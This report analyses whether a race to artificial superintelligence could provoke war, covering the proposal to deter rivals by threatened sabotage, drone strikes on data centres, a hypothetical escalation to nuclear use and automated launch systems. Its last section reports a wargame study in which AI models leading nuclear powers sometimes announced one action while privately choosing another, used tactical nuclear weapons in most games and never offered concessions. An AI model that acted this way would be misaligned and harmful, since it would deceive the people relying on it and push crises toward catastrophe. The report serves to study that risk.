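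American and Soviet leaders considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s and decided against it. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman ask whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help stop the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers ruled out an unprovoked American strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. Some American officials had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power too little to justify a war.

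The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after its troops had fought Chinese forces on the border. A Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The Americans made clear that they disapproved. China soon agreed to talks, so the Soviet government may have mainly wanted to frighten it. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, although it had few means of delivering one.

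In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), a statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, if the two had fought before, if that country's government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Attacks were rare, and most took place during wars that had started for other reasons. The targets were the programmes of Germany, Japan, Iraq and Iran. Since then, Israel has bombed a Syrian reactor, in 2007, and Israel and the United States have bombed Iranian sites, in 2025.

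Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and no other state deliberately bombed their programmes before they succeeded. This is good evidence that governments usually put up with a dangerous shift in power. It is weaker evidence about ASI, because China's bomb made China harder to attack but didn't make anyone else defenceless. A government that expected a rival's ASI to disarm it would face a greater loss than Johnson or Khrushchev did. The other main difference makes an attack less likely, because states that have bombed nuclear programmes usually chose opponents that could do them little harm in return, while the United States and China could each do an attacker serious harm.

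In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then published a list of dozens more American-owned targets. Iran was already at war and wasn't trying to stop anyone from building AGI, so we can infer little from the attacks about whether a state would strike for that reason. But they make it harder to assume that an enemy would treat data centres as off limits.

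### Reasons to hold back

Many governments may not believe in ASI strongly enough to fight over it. Suppose the laggard in the worked example thinks ASI might cut its odds of winning to 2 percent, and that otherwise they will stay at 40 percent. With a war cost of 0.15, it will prefer peace as long as it puts the chance of that drop below one in three. With a war cost of 0.50, it will prefer peace even if it is certain of the drop. One of Delaney's readers expects ASI to look mostly like a harmless commercial product while its military uses develop slowly and out of sight. Rivals might then see it as they once saw the spread of computers through armed forces, which nobody considered a reason for war.

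*The Manhattan Trap* would expect rivals to leave an ASI project alone under any of three conditions: they don't believe ASI is important, they don't notice the project, or they think they could win the race themselves. Its co-authors doubt that a project of the necessary size could stay secret. They also point out that people who want the United States to race can't rely on Chinese disbelief, because the case for racing assumes that governments understand how important ASI is.

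Even a government that believes in ASI has to decide when to attack. It would have to do so before the leading state gains its advantage, but CNAS warns that AGI might arrive gradually, without any event that outsiders could observe. Intelligence agencies could report for years that a rival was getting closer. Most leaders would find it easier to order another assessment than a war, and could keep doing so until it was too late. A false alarm could instead lead them to attack, particularly if officials had already decided how much progress they would tolerate.

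The hope of catching up is probably the strongest restraint on China today. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and IAPS's analysis stresses that the size of the gap matters, not who first crosses some threshold. If the United States reached ASI a week before China, China would probably remain a great power. Mueller suggests that China may prefer to be a "fast follower", letting Americans do the expensive research and then using it better. A fast follower would want to steal American research, and bombing the laboratories would destroy what it hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether the US government could control and use an AGI that belonged to a private company.

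This restraint would weaken if the gap grew. Tighter chip controls, better security at AI companies and an end to publishing model weights would all help the United States keep its lead, but they would also give China less reason to wait.

A state that is falling behind may also doubt that a strike would work. Destroying a few data centres would delay the leader and cost it money, but its researchers would still know how to build the models, and copies of the weights could survive elsewhere. The attacker would need to eliminate the lead, which is harder than interrupting a single training run. It might also attack chip factories, including those in Taiwan, but its own economy might depend on them. After an attack, the leader would probably treat its AI programme as a wartime project and spend far more on it, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after the attack on its Osirak reactor.

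Weisiger thinks the advantages of being first to AGI are easy to overstate. Policymakers who agreed would have less reason to keep their work secret or to rush, and by the same reasoning less reason to attack a rival that was ahead. But military advantage isn't a government's only concern. Strange Cities' *AI takeoff and nuclear war* lists national pride as a possible contributor to war. Leaders may refuse to trade away any of their country's sovereignty because they think refusing is noble, or because they are afraid of looking unpatriotic. Pride could lead a government to reject a settlement that would leave its people safer, though it wouldn't start a war by itself.

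### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of attacks on nuclear programmes, argues in the Perry World House collection that slowing AI down could make war more likely, even if it makes the shift in power more gradual. She considers the most dangerous time to be the "pre-AGI zone", when everyone expects powerful AI but nobody knows how close a rival is or what it intends. The longer this lasts, the more chances governments have to assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

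Kreps would shorten this period by developing AGI quickly and letting rivals see the progress. Governments and companies could publish test results and disclose how much computing power they were using, and outsiders could check some of this against data centres' electricity use. Kreps also expects AGI to help, because a government could use it to simulate, for example, how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions might lead to fighting. If rivals used similar simulations, they might at least agree on which actions were dangerous.

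Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, reaches a very different conclusion in another chapter of the same collection. He doesn't answer Kreps directly, but he sees speed itself as a danger. Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after years of work on strategy, diplomacy and direct contact between the two armed forces, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government might conclude that it was about to pass a point of no return and attack on incomplete information. Competition also leads companies to cut corners. Brundage notes that AI companies now often give outside testers only days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier they sometimes held a model back for many months.

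The two largely worry about different causes of war. Kreps's proposal addresses private information. In the earlier example, the leader and the laggard put their own chances of winning at 75 and 60 percent. If better information brought both to agree on 60 and 40, their combined minimum demands would fall from 1.05 to 0.70, leaving plenty of room for a deal. But the same information might show the laggard that its chance of winning was about to fall from 40 percent to 2 percent. Openness would then replace a misunderstanding with a commitment problem, which faster progress would make worse. Delaney thinks more transparency would probably reduce the risk of war overall, but accepts that it could also alarm a government that had not realised how far behind it was.

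AGI might come too late to aid diplomacy as Kreps hopes, because a state that is falling behind would have to attack before the leader's AGI was powerful enough to be decisive. For AGI to help, that state would also have to trust simulations from a system that its rival might have built. Kreps acknowledges that a country that opened its programme first could lose out to one that kept its own secret.

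She assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would leave time to agree on what to disclose. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been much closer to his timetable than to hers. The case for openness doesn't depend on her forecast, but governments may have only a few years to arrange it, while the balance of power is already shifting.

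## Threatening sabotage to stop a rival's project

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence project could threaten to sabotage it before the two sides go to war over it. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a policy based on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect great powers to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state control of the world, or to produce an AI that nobody controls. If every government knows this, none has much to gain by trying to build superintelligence alone. They named the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

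The United States and China would each threaten to sabotage the other's projects, while ordinary AI development continued in both countries. Other powers could make the same threat. IAPS suggests that Russia may have more reason to attack than China, because Russia can't hope to compete in AI.

### The ladder of sabotage

A saboteur would start with mild measures and escalate only if the rival continued. It would first spy on the project, then secretly interfere with its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks against it. Next it would physically attack data centres and their power supplies, and finally targets unrelated to AI. Delaney, in the IAPS analysis, adds the assassination of leading AI researchers and, as the most extreme step, nuclear strikes. Each step shows how serious the saboteur is and gives the rival a chance to stop.

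*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists several measures in the proposal for keeping this process under control. Rivals would discuss which activities would provoke an attack, make known how their responses would escalate, and allow inspections of each other's data centres. The original paper also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

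Governments would also have to keep their AI projects vulnerable enough for rivals to sabotage. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which left their cities exposed to each other's missiles. But they kept their means of retaliation safe, whereas under MAIM a state would leave exposed the data centres that its economy and armed forces use every day.

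### A forecast and a policy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM both as a description of the situation states are already in and as a policy worth supporting. A reader could accept either claim without the other. Someone could expect governments to sabotage each other's projects but think the results would be disastrous, or like the policy but doubt that any government will adopt it.

Some evidence supports this description. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which are easy to find, and intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks against it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default, but one that would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and damage it enough.

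There is much less evidence that governments are willing to act. *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked why states were not already threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects, apart from controlling exports. MIRI wants to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, so it has no objection in principle to stopping a project by force. Early in 2026, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* still found neither the United States nor China behaving as if a decisive disadvantage were near. Mazarr, who works at RAND, reports that most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

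To judge whether MAIM is a good policy, Delaney suggests comparing three outcomes: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or there is no sabotage and the United States builds ASI alone. Suppose an American official values a future dominated by the United States at 1, a future shared with China at 0.8, and both nuclear war and loss of control at 0. Suppose a slowdown raises the chance of keeping control of ASI from 50 to 80 percent. The slowdown is worth 0.64 and racing is worth 0.5, so threatening sabotage is the better policy if it carries less than about a 22 percent chance of nuclear war. If racing offered a 70 percent chance of keeping control, it would be better even if the threats carried no risk of nuclear war. A Chinese official who saw no value in American dominance would accept far more risk to prevent it.

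### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks most of the features that made nuclear deterrence reliable.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that looks too dangerous |
| What a rival can observe | Missiles in flight, and usually who fired them | Data centres and chips, but much less of the software |
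| Whether the response would work | Surviving warheads would almost certainly destroy cities | Sabotage might only delay the project |
| What the responding state risks | Little that it hasn't already lost | A war that has not yet started |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they meant the comparison with nuclear deterrence only loosely. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on stopping a project before it becomes dangerous, so a state does not need forces that can survive a first strike. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This answers some of the objections, but the example is not reassuring. The United States ended up bombing Iran, and the risk was tolerable because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

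Mazarr thinks the difference makes MAIM more dangerous. The Cold War stayed fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the policy. A state with a secure nuclear force can also wait, since it will still be able to retaliate later. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may find its rival's AI can block any attack.

### Where to draw the line

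Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to treat an "intelligence recursion" as a red line. They mean AI research that runs without human researchers, whereas today AI assists them. Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach the line in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack.

A small increase in automation near the line can also speed up research a great deal. By Thorstad's bottleneck arithmetic, automating 90 percent of the work makes research ten times faster, and automating 99 percent makes it 100 times faster. A foreign intelligence agency would have to tell 90 percent from 99 percent. Amodei's account of 2026 describes a similarly gradual change, with AI increasingly helping to build its successors and no obvious month when a rival could have announced that the United States had gone too far.

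MIRI thinks the full automation of AI research is about the last point at which a rival could react. An AI that is good at programming is usually also useful for AI research, and developers can make a finished model considerably more capable by giving it better tools. If the final stage took only days or weeks, a rival would probably notice too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the final stage lasts months or years in most projections.

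Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by shutting down the power grid. Still, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless. The power-grid example is also imperfect because an attacker knows when it is attacking a power grid, while a company that makes its models slightly better every month may not know when it has alarmed a foreign government.

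Mild sabotage could itself serve as a warning. If China disrupted an American training run, the United States would learn roughly what China would not tolerate, and the two could negotiate before anyone fired a missile. But the United States would have to know who did it and why. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can deter even when nobody can trace the sabotage, since developers will fear losing their work whoever is responsible. That may be true of deterrence in general, but anonymous sabotage is a poor way to send a warning, because the victim might blame the wrong country or mistake the damage for a technical fault.

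MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are far easier to monitor than research. But such a rule would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. It would also be harder to introduce now than in early 2025, because the leading companies have kept building data centres since then.

### What a rival can see

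Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that governments could track each other's progress well enough even if they agreed on a red line. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to track, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much and are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, although DeepSeek was a known company with a public product.

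A government could misjudge whether a rival is seeking superintelligence. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or might miss a real bid that used an unfamiliar design. False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is making such a bid, and an intelligence agency detects 90 percent of real bids but also raises the alarm in 10 percent of cases where there is no bid. Only about 32 percent of its alarms would be correct, so a president who ordered sabotage after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

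Better spying would reduce these errors, but it could also create new disputes. An agent who can measure a project's progress can often steal its methods too, and the victim can't easily tell which of the two the agent was sent to do. Arnold thinks spying is currently easier for China, because security at American laboratories is lax and China's closed political system gives it more freedom to hunt for spies. Either government might also spread false information to make its programme look weaker than it is.

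Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that threats of sabotage could even reduce the danger by pushing governments to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government must know what its rival is doing before it can make a credible threat, and without inspections it may not know. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would misjudge each other even without MAIM, but a government that had prepared for sabotage would have a plan ready to use on a false alarm, and officials who had promised to use it.

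### Data centres as targets

The strongest part of the case for MAIM is that AI projects are physically vulnerable. A frontier project needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that a state can't easily hide them underground. If the supply chain for the best chips is disrupted, there are few alternatives. Protecting all this would take years and slow the project down, so a developer in a hurry will probably leave much of it exposed.

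It takes little force to shut down a data centre. In March 2026, an Iranian drone attack on Amazon knocked out two of the three groups of data centres in the company's United Arab Emirates cloud region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage (Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*).

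In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the attack as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centres. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) treats attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war.

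These attacks weaken Wildeford and Delaney's objection to MAIM that governments see training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as unthinkable. The historian Phillips O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects states to regard data centres as legitimate targets and to attack them even in conflicts short of war. But Russia and Ukraine, like Iran, were already at war, whereas sabotage under MAIM would start in peacetime.

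The number of targets is another difficulty. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Ukraine's attacks with smuggled drones suggest that distance protects a country less than it used to, but a few surprise attacks are much easier than a campaign against hundreds of sites. Long-range missiles bring a worse problem because, as Delaney notes, the United States could not tell whether a Chinese missile of the necessary range carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead until it landed.

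Developers could also spread their training over many smaller sites, or bury some of it at great expense. A defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article replied that a state could threaten to attack a large underground data centre while it was under construction. This might work against a building site that satellites can see, but it would do little against computing that a state had scattered among ordinary commercial data centres.

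According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore have reason to prefer security that is good but not excellent, and Delaney lists this among the policies that would follow from MAIM. But weak security also makes models easier to steal, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Frelinger and Mueller instead recommend making the AI industry harder to disrupt.

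### Sabotage that only delays

Threatening to sabotage a rival's project is a form of deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that it will fail, rather than that the punishment for succeeding would outweigh the benefits. MIRI doubts that sabotage would be effective enough, because developers can restart training from a saved copy and replace broken machines. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

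Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a government loses its project if it gives in to a threat of sabotage, and loses about the same if it ignores the threat and is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a project costs 1, success would be worth 20, and the project has a 20 percent chance of surviving sabotage. Trying is then worth 0.2 × 20 − 1, or 3, so the threat does not deter the government. To deter it by denial alone, the saboteur would have to cut the project's chance of survival to below 5 percent. Alternatively, the saboteur could punish the government with a further loss of more than 3.75 whenever the project failed, but that would mean attacking things other than AI, which is much more likely to start a war.

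A cautious government might still give up. Leaders often avoid a gamble that looks good on average if they will probably lose it, and in this example they would lose four times out of five. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop a project. Under the threat of sabotage, a determined rival has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and has reason to avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If the rival protects its project anyway and refuses to talk, other states learn that its intentions are hostile, though possibly too late to do much about it.

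Delay can be valuable, depending on who is delayed. MIRI's essay mentions tabletop exercises in which the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's projects. The attacks slowed both projects but never halted either. If sabotage cut both sides to two-thirds of their normal speed, a seven-month American lead would stretch to ten and a half months, but the gap in capability would stay the same. China would gain on the United States only by doing more damage than it received.

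China might do better by damaging US confidence in its own AI models. Delaney points out that China could tamper with an American model, or just claim to have done so. The US armed forces might then hesitate to put the model in charge of anything important, and would have trouble proving that the claim was false.

### Retaliation

A state that sabotages a nuclear power's most important project has to expect a response. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The United States could go further and promise severe retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, while protecting and concealing them. Chinese leaders might then choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

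Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to shift as governments understand the stakes, as it did on mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But both governments would have to see sabotage this way during a crisis. A president whose country had just lost a data centre would be under great pressure to call the sabotage an attack, and the developers would insist that they had only been training a commercial model.

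The danger grows if both sides think they have little time. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government studies the other's research with near-paranoid intensity and neither knows when the critical moment has come. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would face much the same danger without MAIM, and that a known series of escalating responses would at least slow them down. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

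### One analyst's estimate

In December 2025, after reviewing these arguments for IAPS, Delaney estimated a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States built ASI alone. This is one analyst's rough judgement and isn't based on data. Delaney was unsure partly because many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence.

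If China did expect this, Delaney thought there was a 60 percent chance that it would act, since the logic was strong but leaders might find it hard to give the order. Delaney put the chance that the United States would then back down at 60 percent as well, because most Americans would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China would probably agree to restrain its own projects in return. But Washington might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, or hawks might win the argument. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 percent, which Delaney described as the chance that the dynamic slows AI development by at least six months.

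| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Delaney's figures (70%, 60%, 60%) | 25% |
| Each figure 10 points higher | 39% |
| Each figure 10 points lower | 15% |
| China is certain to expect disempowerment | 36% |
| China is certain to act if it expects this | 42% |
| The United States is certain to back down | 42% |
| Only a 10% chance that China expects disempowerment | 4% |

Modest changes to all three figures move the result from 15 to 39 percent, and no single change raises it above 42 percent. Someone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, and expects Chinese leaders to agree, would choose a figure near the bottom of the table. The steps also affect each other. China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back, and the United States might not race if it expected to back down.

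Delaney's definitions suggest a different reading of the 25 percent. The second step counts as having happened only if Chinese attacks delay American AI by six months or more, so the chance of such a delay is 42 percent. On this reading, the 25 percent is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down. The remaining 17 percent is the chance that China seriously damages the American project but the United States refuses to stop.

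## How a limited attack could grow into total war

If China sabotaged an American AI project and the United States refused to stop work on it, each government might answer the other's last move with a slightly stronger one. Strategists call this escalation, and it could lead to a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

### An invented crisis

The following crisis is an illustration, not a forecast. Chinese intelligence reports that an American company has fully automated its AI research, and that China may soon be unable to catch up or to stop it. Some officials doubt the report, but it describes a threat to the state's survival, so even a small chance that it is right seems enough to justify action. Mazarr warns that a government in this position may fear subjugation, and that great powers have sometimes responded to such threats with preventive war. The crisis could end here if Chinese leaders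 demanded better evidence or decided they could still catch up.

Instead, China secretly sabotages the company's training runs. The risk looks small because the sabotage kills nobody and China can deny it. The Americans might mistake the damage for a technical fault, or repair it quietly. But suppose the damage spreads to other customers of the same cloud company, including hospitals and an air base. American officials now have to work out who was responsible and what they meant to hit. In an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players acting as the president's senior security advisers responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. Officials in a real crisis might also have to ask whether any government was behind the attack.

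The United States retaliates by disabling the networks of several Chinese AI companies. The president wants to show that sabotage will be punished, and Congress is angry. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise in which some members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. A secret response that matched the original damage might still end the exchange, because neither government would have to back down in public.

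China then decides that cyberattacks will only delay the project, and destroys two data centres and the power stations that supply them. People die, and part of a city loses electricity. The data centres also ran software for the American armed forces, so the attack weakens the military too. *Red Kraken*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS of AI-directed cyber campaigns, describes a similar problem at ports that handle military cargo. Even a three-day disruption could delay American forces while leaders tried to determine whether China was sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one. China could reduce the confusion by attacking only isolated data centres and promising to stop when the project stopped, but this would work only if the United States believed the promise.

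Both sides next attack each other's military networks, since whoever loses its communications first may lose the war. Some satellites and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle can look like the start of a disarming nuclear strike. Even if the two governments agreed to leave nuclear command systems alone, an intruder in a network used by both kinds of forces might still threaten those systems. Each side can also misread the other's attempts at restraint. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

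Each government now puts its nuclear forces on alert. China loads stored warheads onto missiles and scatters its mobile launchers, and the United States sends more submarines to sea. These steps make the weapons harder to destroy but also quicker to use. Alerts don't have to lead to war. The United States raised its nuclear alert level during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the Soviet Union did not respond in kind, and the crisis passed.

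In the hypothetical crisis, one side finally fires a few nuclear weapons at military targets, hoping to shock the other into stopping. The other side might stop, since any further action could lead to the destruction of its cities. Or it might fire back, fearing that doing nothing would invite more attacks. By then, the fighting has damaged the communications the two governments would need to arrange a ceasefire. If each side keeps retaliating, the result is total war.

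This crisis escalates in six steps after the first intelligence report. If each step had a 50 percent chance of following the one before, the chance of nuclear use would be 1.6 percent. At 80 percent per step, it would be 26 percent. The final risk therefore depends heavily on how likely leaders are to escalate at each stage. The steps would also share causes, since a government convinced that its survival is at stake is more likely to take all of them.

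### The fear of striking too late

An alert is dangerous mainly because each side may come to believe that war is unavoidable and that it would lose less by striking first. Strategists use the term "crisis instability" for a situation that encourages this belief.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if the enemy struck first, and 80 if it struck first itself and destroyed some of the enemy's weapons. If nobody strikes, it loses nothing. Striking first then makes sense only if the government believes there is more than an 80 percent chance that the enemy is about to attack. If both sides have secure nuclear forces, a first strike might cut the loss only to 98, so the government would need to be more than 98 percent sure. But if it believed that AI-guided targeting could cut the loss to 30, any chance above 30 percent would be enough.

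The enemy can make the same calculation. If both governments think a first strike would save a great deal, each has more reason to expect an attack, and therefore more reason to launch one.

Mistakes add to the danger, especially if a government has authorized local commanders to fire when they lose contact with the capital. Warning systems have raised false alarms before. In November 1979 a training program made American screens show a massive Soviet attack, but officers checked other sensors and found nothing. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five.

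The same alarm is more convincing in a crisis. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has only about a 1 percent chance of being real, and officers should distrust it. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100, the same alarm has a 91 percent chance of being real. Officers would then have good reason to believe it, although about one alarm in eleven would still be false.

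### Taiwan

The United States and China could also go to war over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and the United States helps to arm. By common estimates, Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC, which owns most of the factories that make them, has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but American AI companies still depend heavily on Taiwan.

A blockade of Taiwan would let China slow American AI without attacking American soil. The effect would be gradual, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. A blockade might help if China thought it had three years to stop an American superintelligence, but it would do almost nothing if China thought it had three months. China would then have to attack the data centres themselves. Chip controls also give China less to lose if Taiwanese production stops, because they limit the advanced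 chips it can buy there, although it still imports many ordinary ones.

An AI crisis could spread to Taiwan even if neither government wanted it to. After an attack on its data centres, the United States might send ships to protect Taiwan's chip factories. China might see this as support for Taiwan's independence, or as preparation for a wider war, and move its own forces. Conversely, if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, each would have less reason to spare the other's data centres.

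American analysts have simulated the use of nuclear weapons in such a war. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes an exercise that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, designed to find gaps in American military capabilities. An exercise with that purpose assumes that a nuclear war could stay limited, so it can't show whether one would.

### Machine speed and the decision to launch

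AI could leave leaders too little time to stop a crisis. If each side needs six hours to answer the other's move, ten moves take two and a half days, which is long enough for leaders to talk, sleep and change their minds. If automated systems answer within a minute, the same ten moves take at most ten minutes.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that interacting machines could start "flash wars" in this way. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive the American stock market down about 9 percent, most of it within minutes. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Nobody has the authority to impose such a pause on two states at war.

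So far, most concern about machine speed involves conventional and cyber weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is ever likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. It argues that AI will probably make humans more likely to choose war by feeding arms races, causing miscalculation and speeding up events.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge. They think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that were falling further behind, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. By most accounts, the system monitored for nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, a small crew in a deep bunker could order a launch without hearing from Moscow. A few people therefore seem to have remained in the process, but they would have had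 almost no information of their own.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control such decisions. As of 2025, Russia had made no comparable public pledge. None of these promises is a treaty or includes a way to check compliance. Outsiders can count missiles from satellite images, but they can't see whether the command software requires a human order.

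Even if states keep these pledges, a president with ten minutes to decide and no evidence except an AI's judgement that an attack is under way would be formally in control but might have little real choice. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders could come to rely too heavily on such judgements in a crisis, even though enemies can trick AI systems, which may also miss things that people grasp intuitively.

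The American and Chinese governments are still discussing the subject. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that AI was on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese view of which further steps the two countries could take.

### Nuclear crises played by AI models

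Nobody has observed a nuclear war between states, so researchers study escalation through games. Some now use AI models as the players.

The most detailed of these experiments is in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where three models led rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with more than 300 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear attack. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

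In 95 percent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
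| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In the war games, models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and an accident raised it to the maximum. GPT-5.2 had described one of these choices as "strictly limited" to military targets. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of games.

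GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of the time. This is relevant to a race to superintelligence because a state that expects to lose its power to resist by a certain date also faces a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne can't be certain that time pressure alone caused the change.

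After one model made a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a token gesture to complete surrender. If governments behaved like this, a threat to escalate would usually make a crisis worse.

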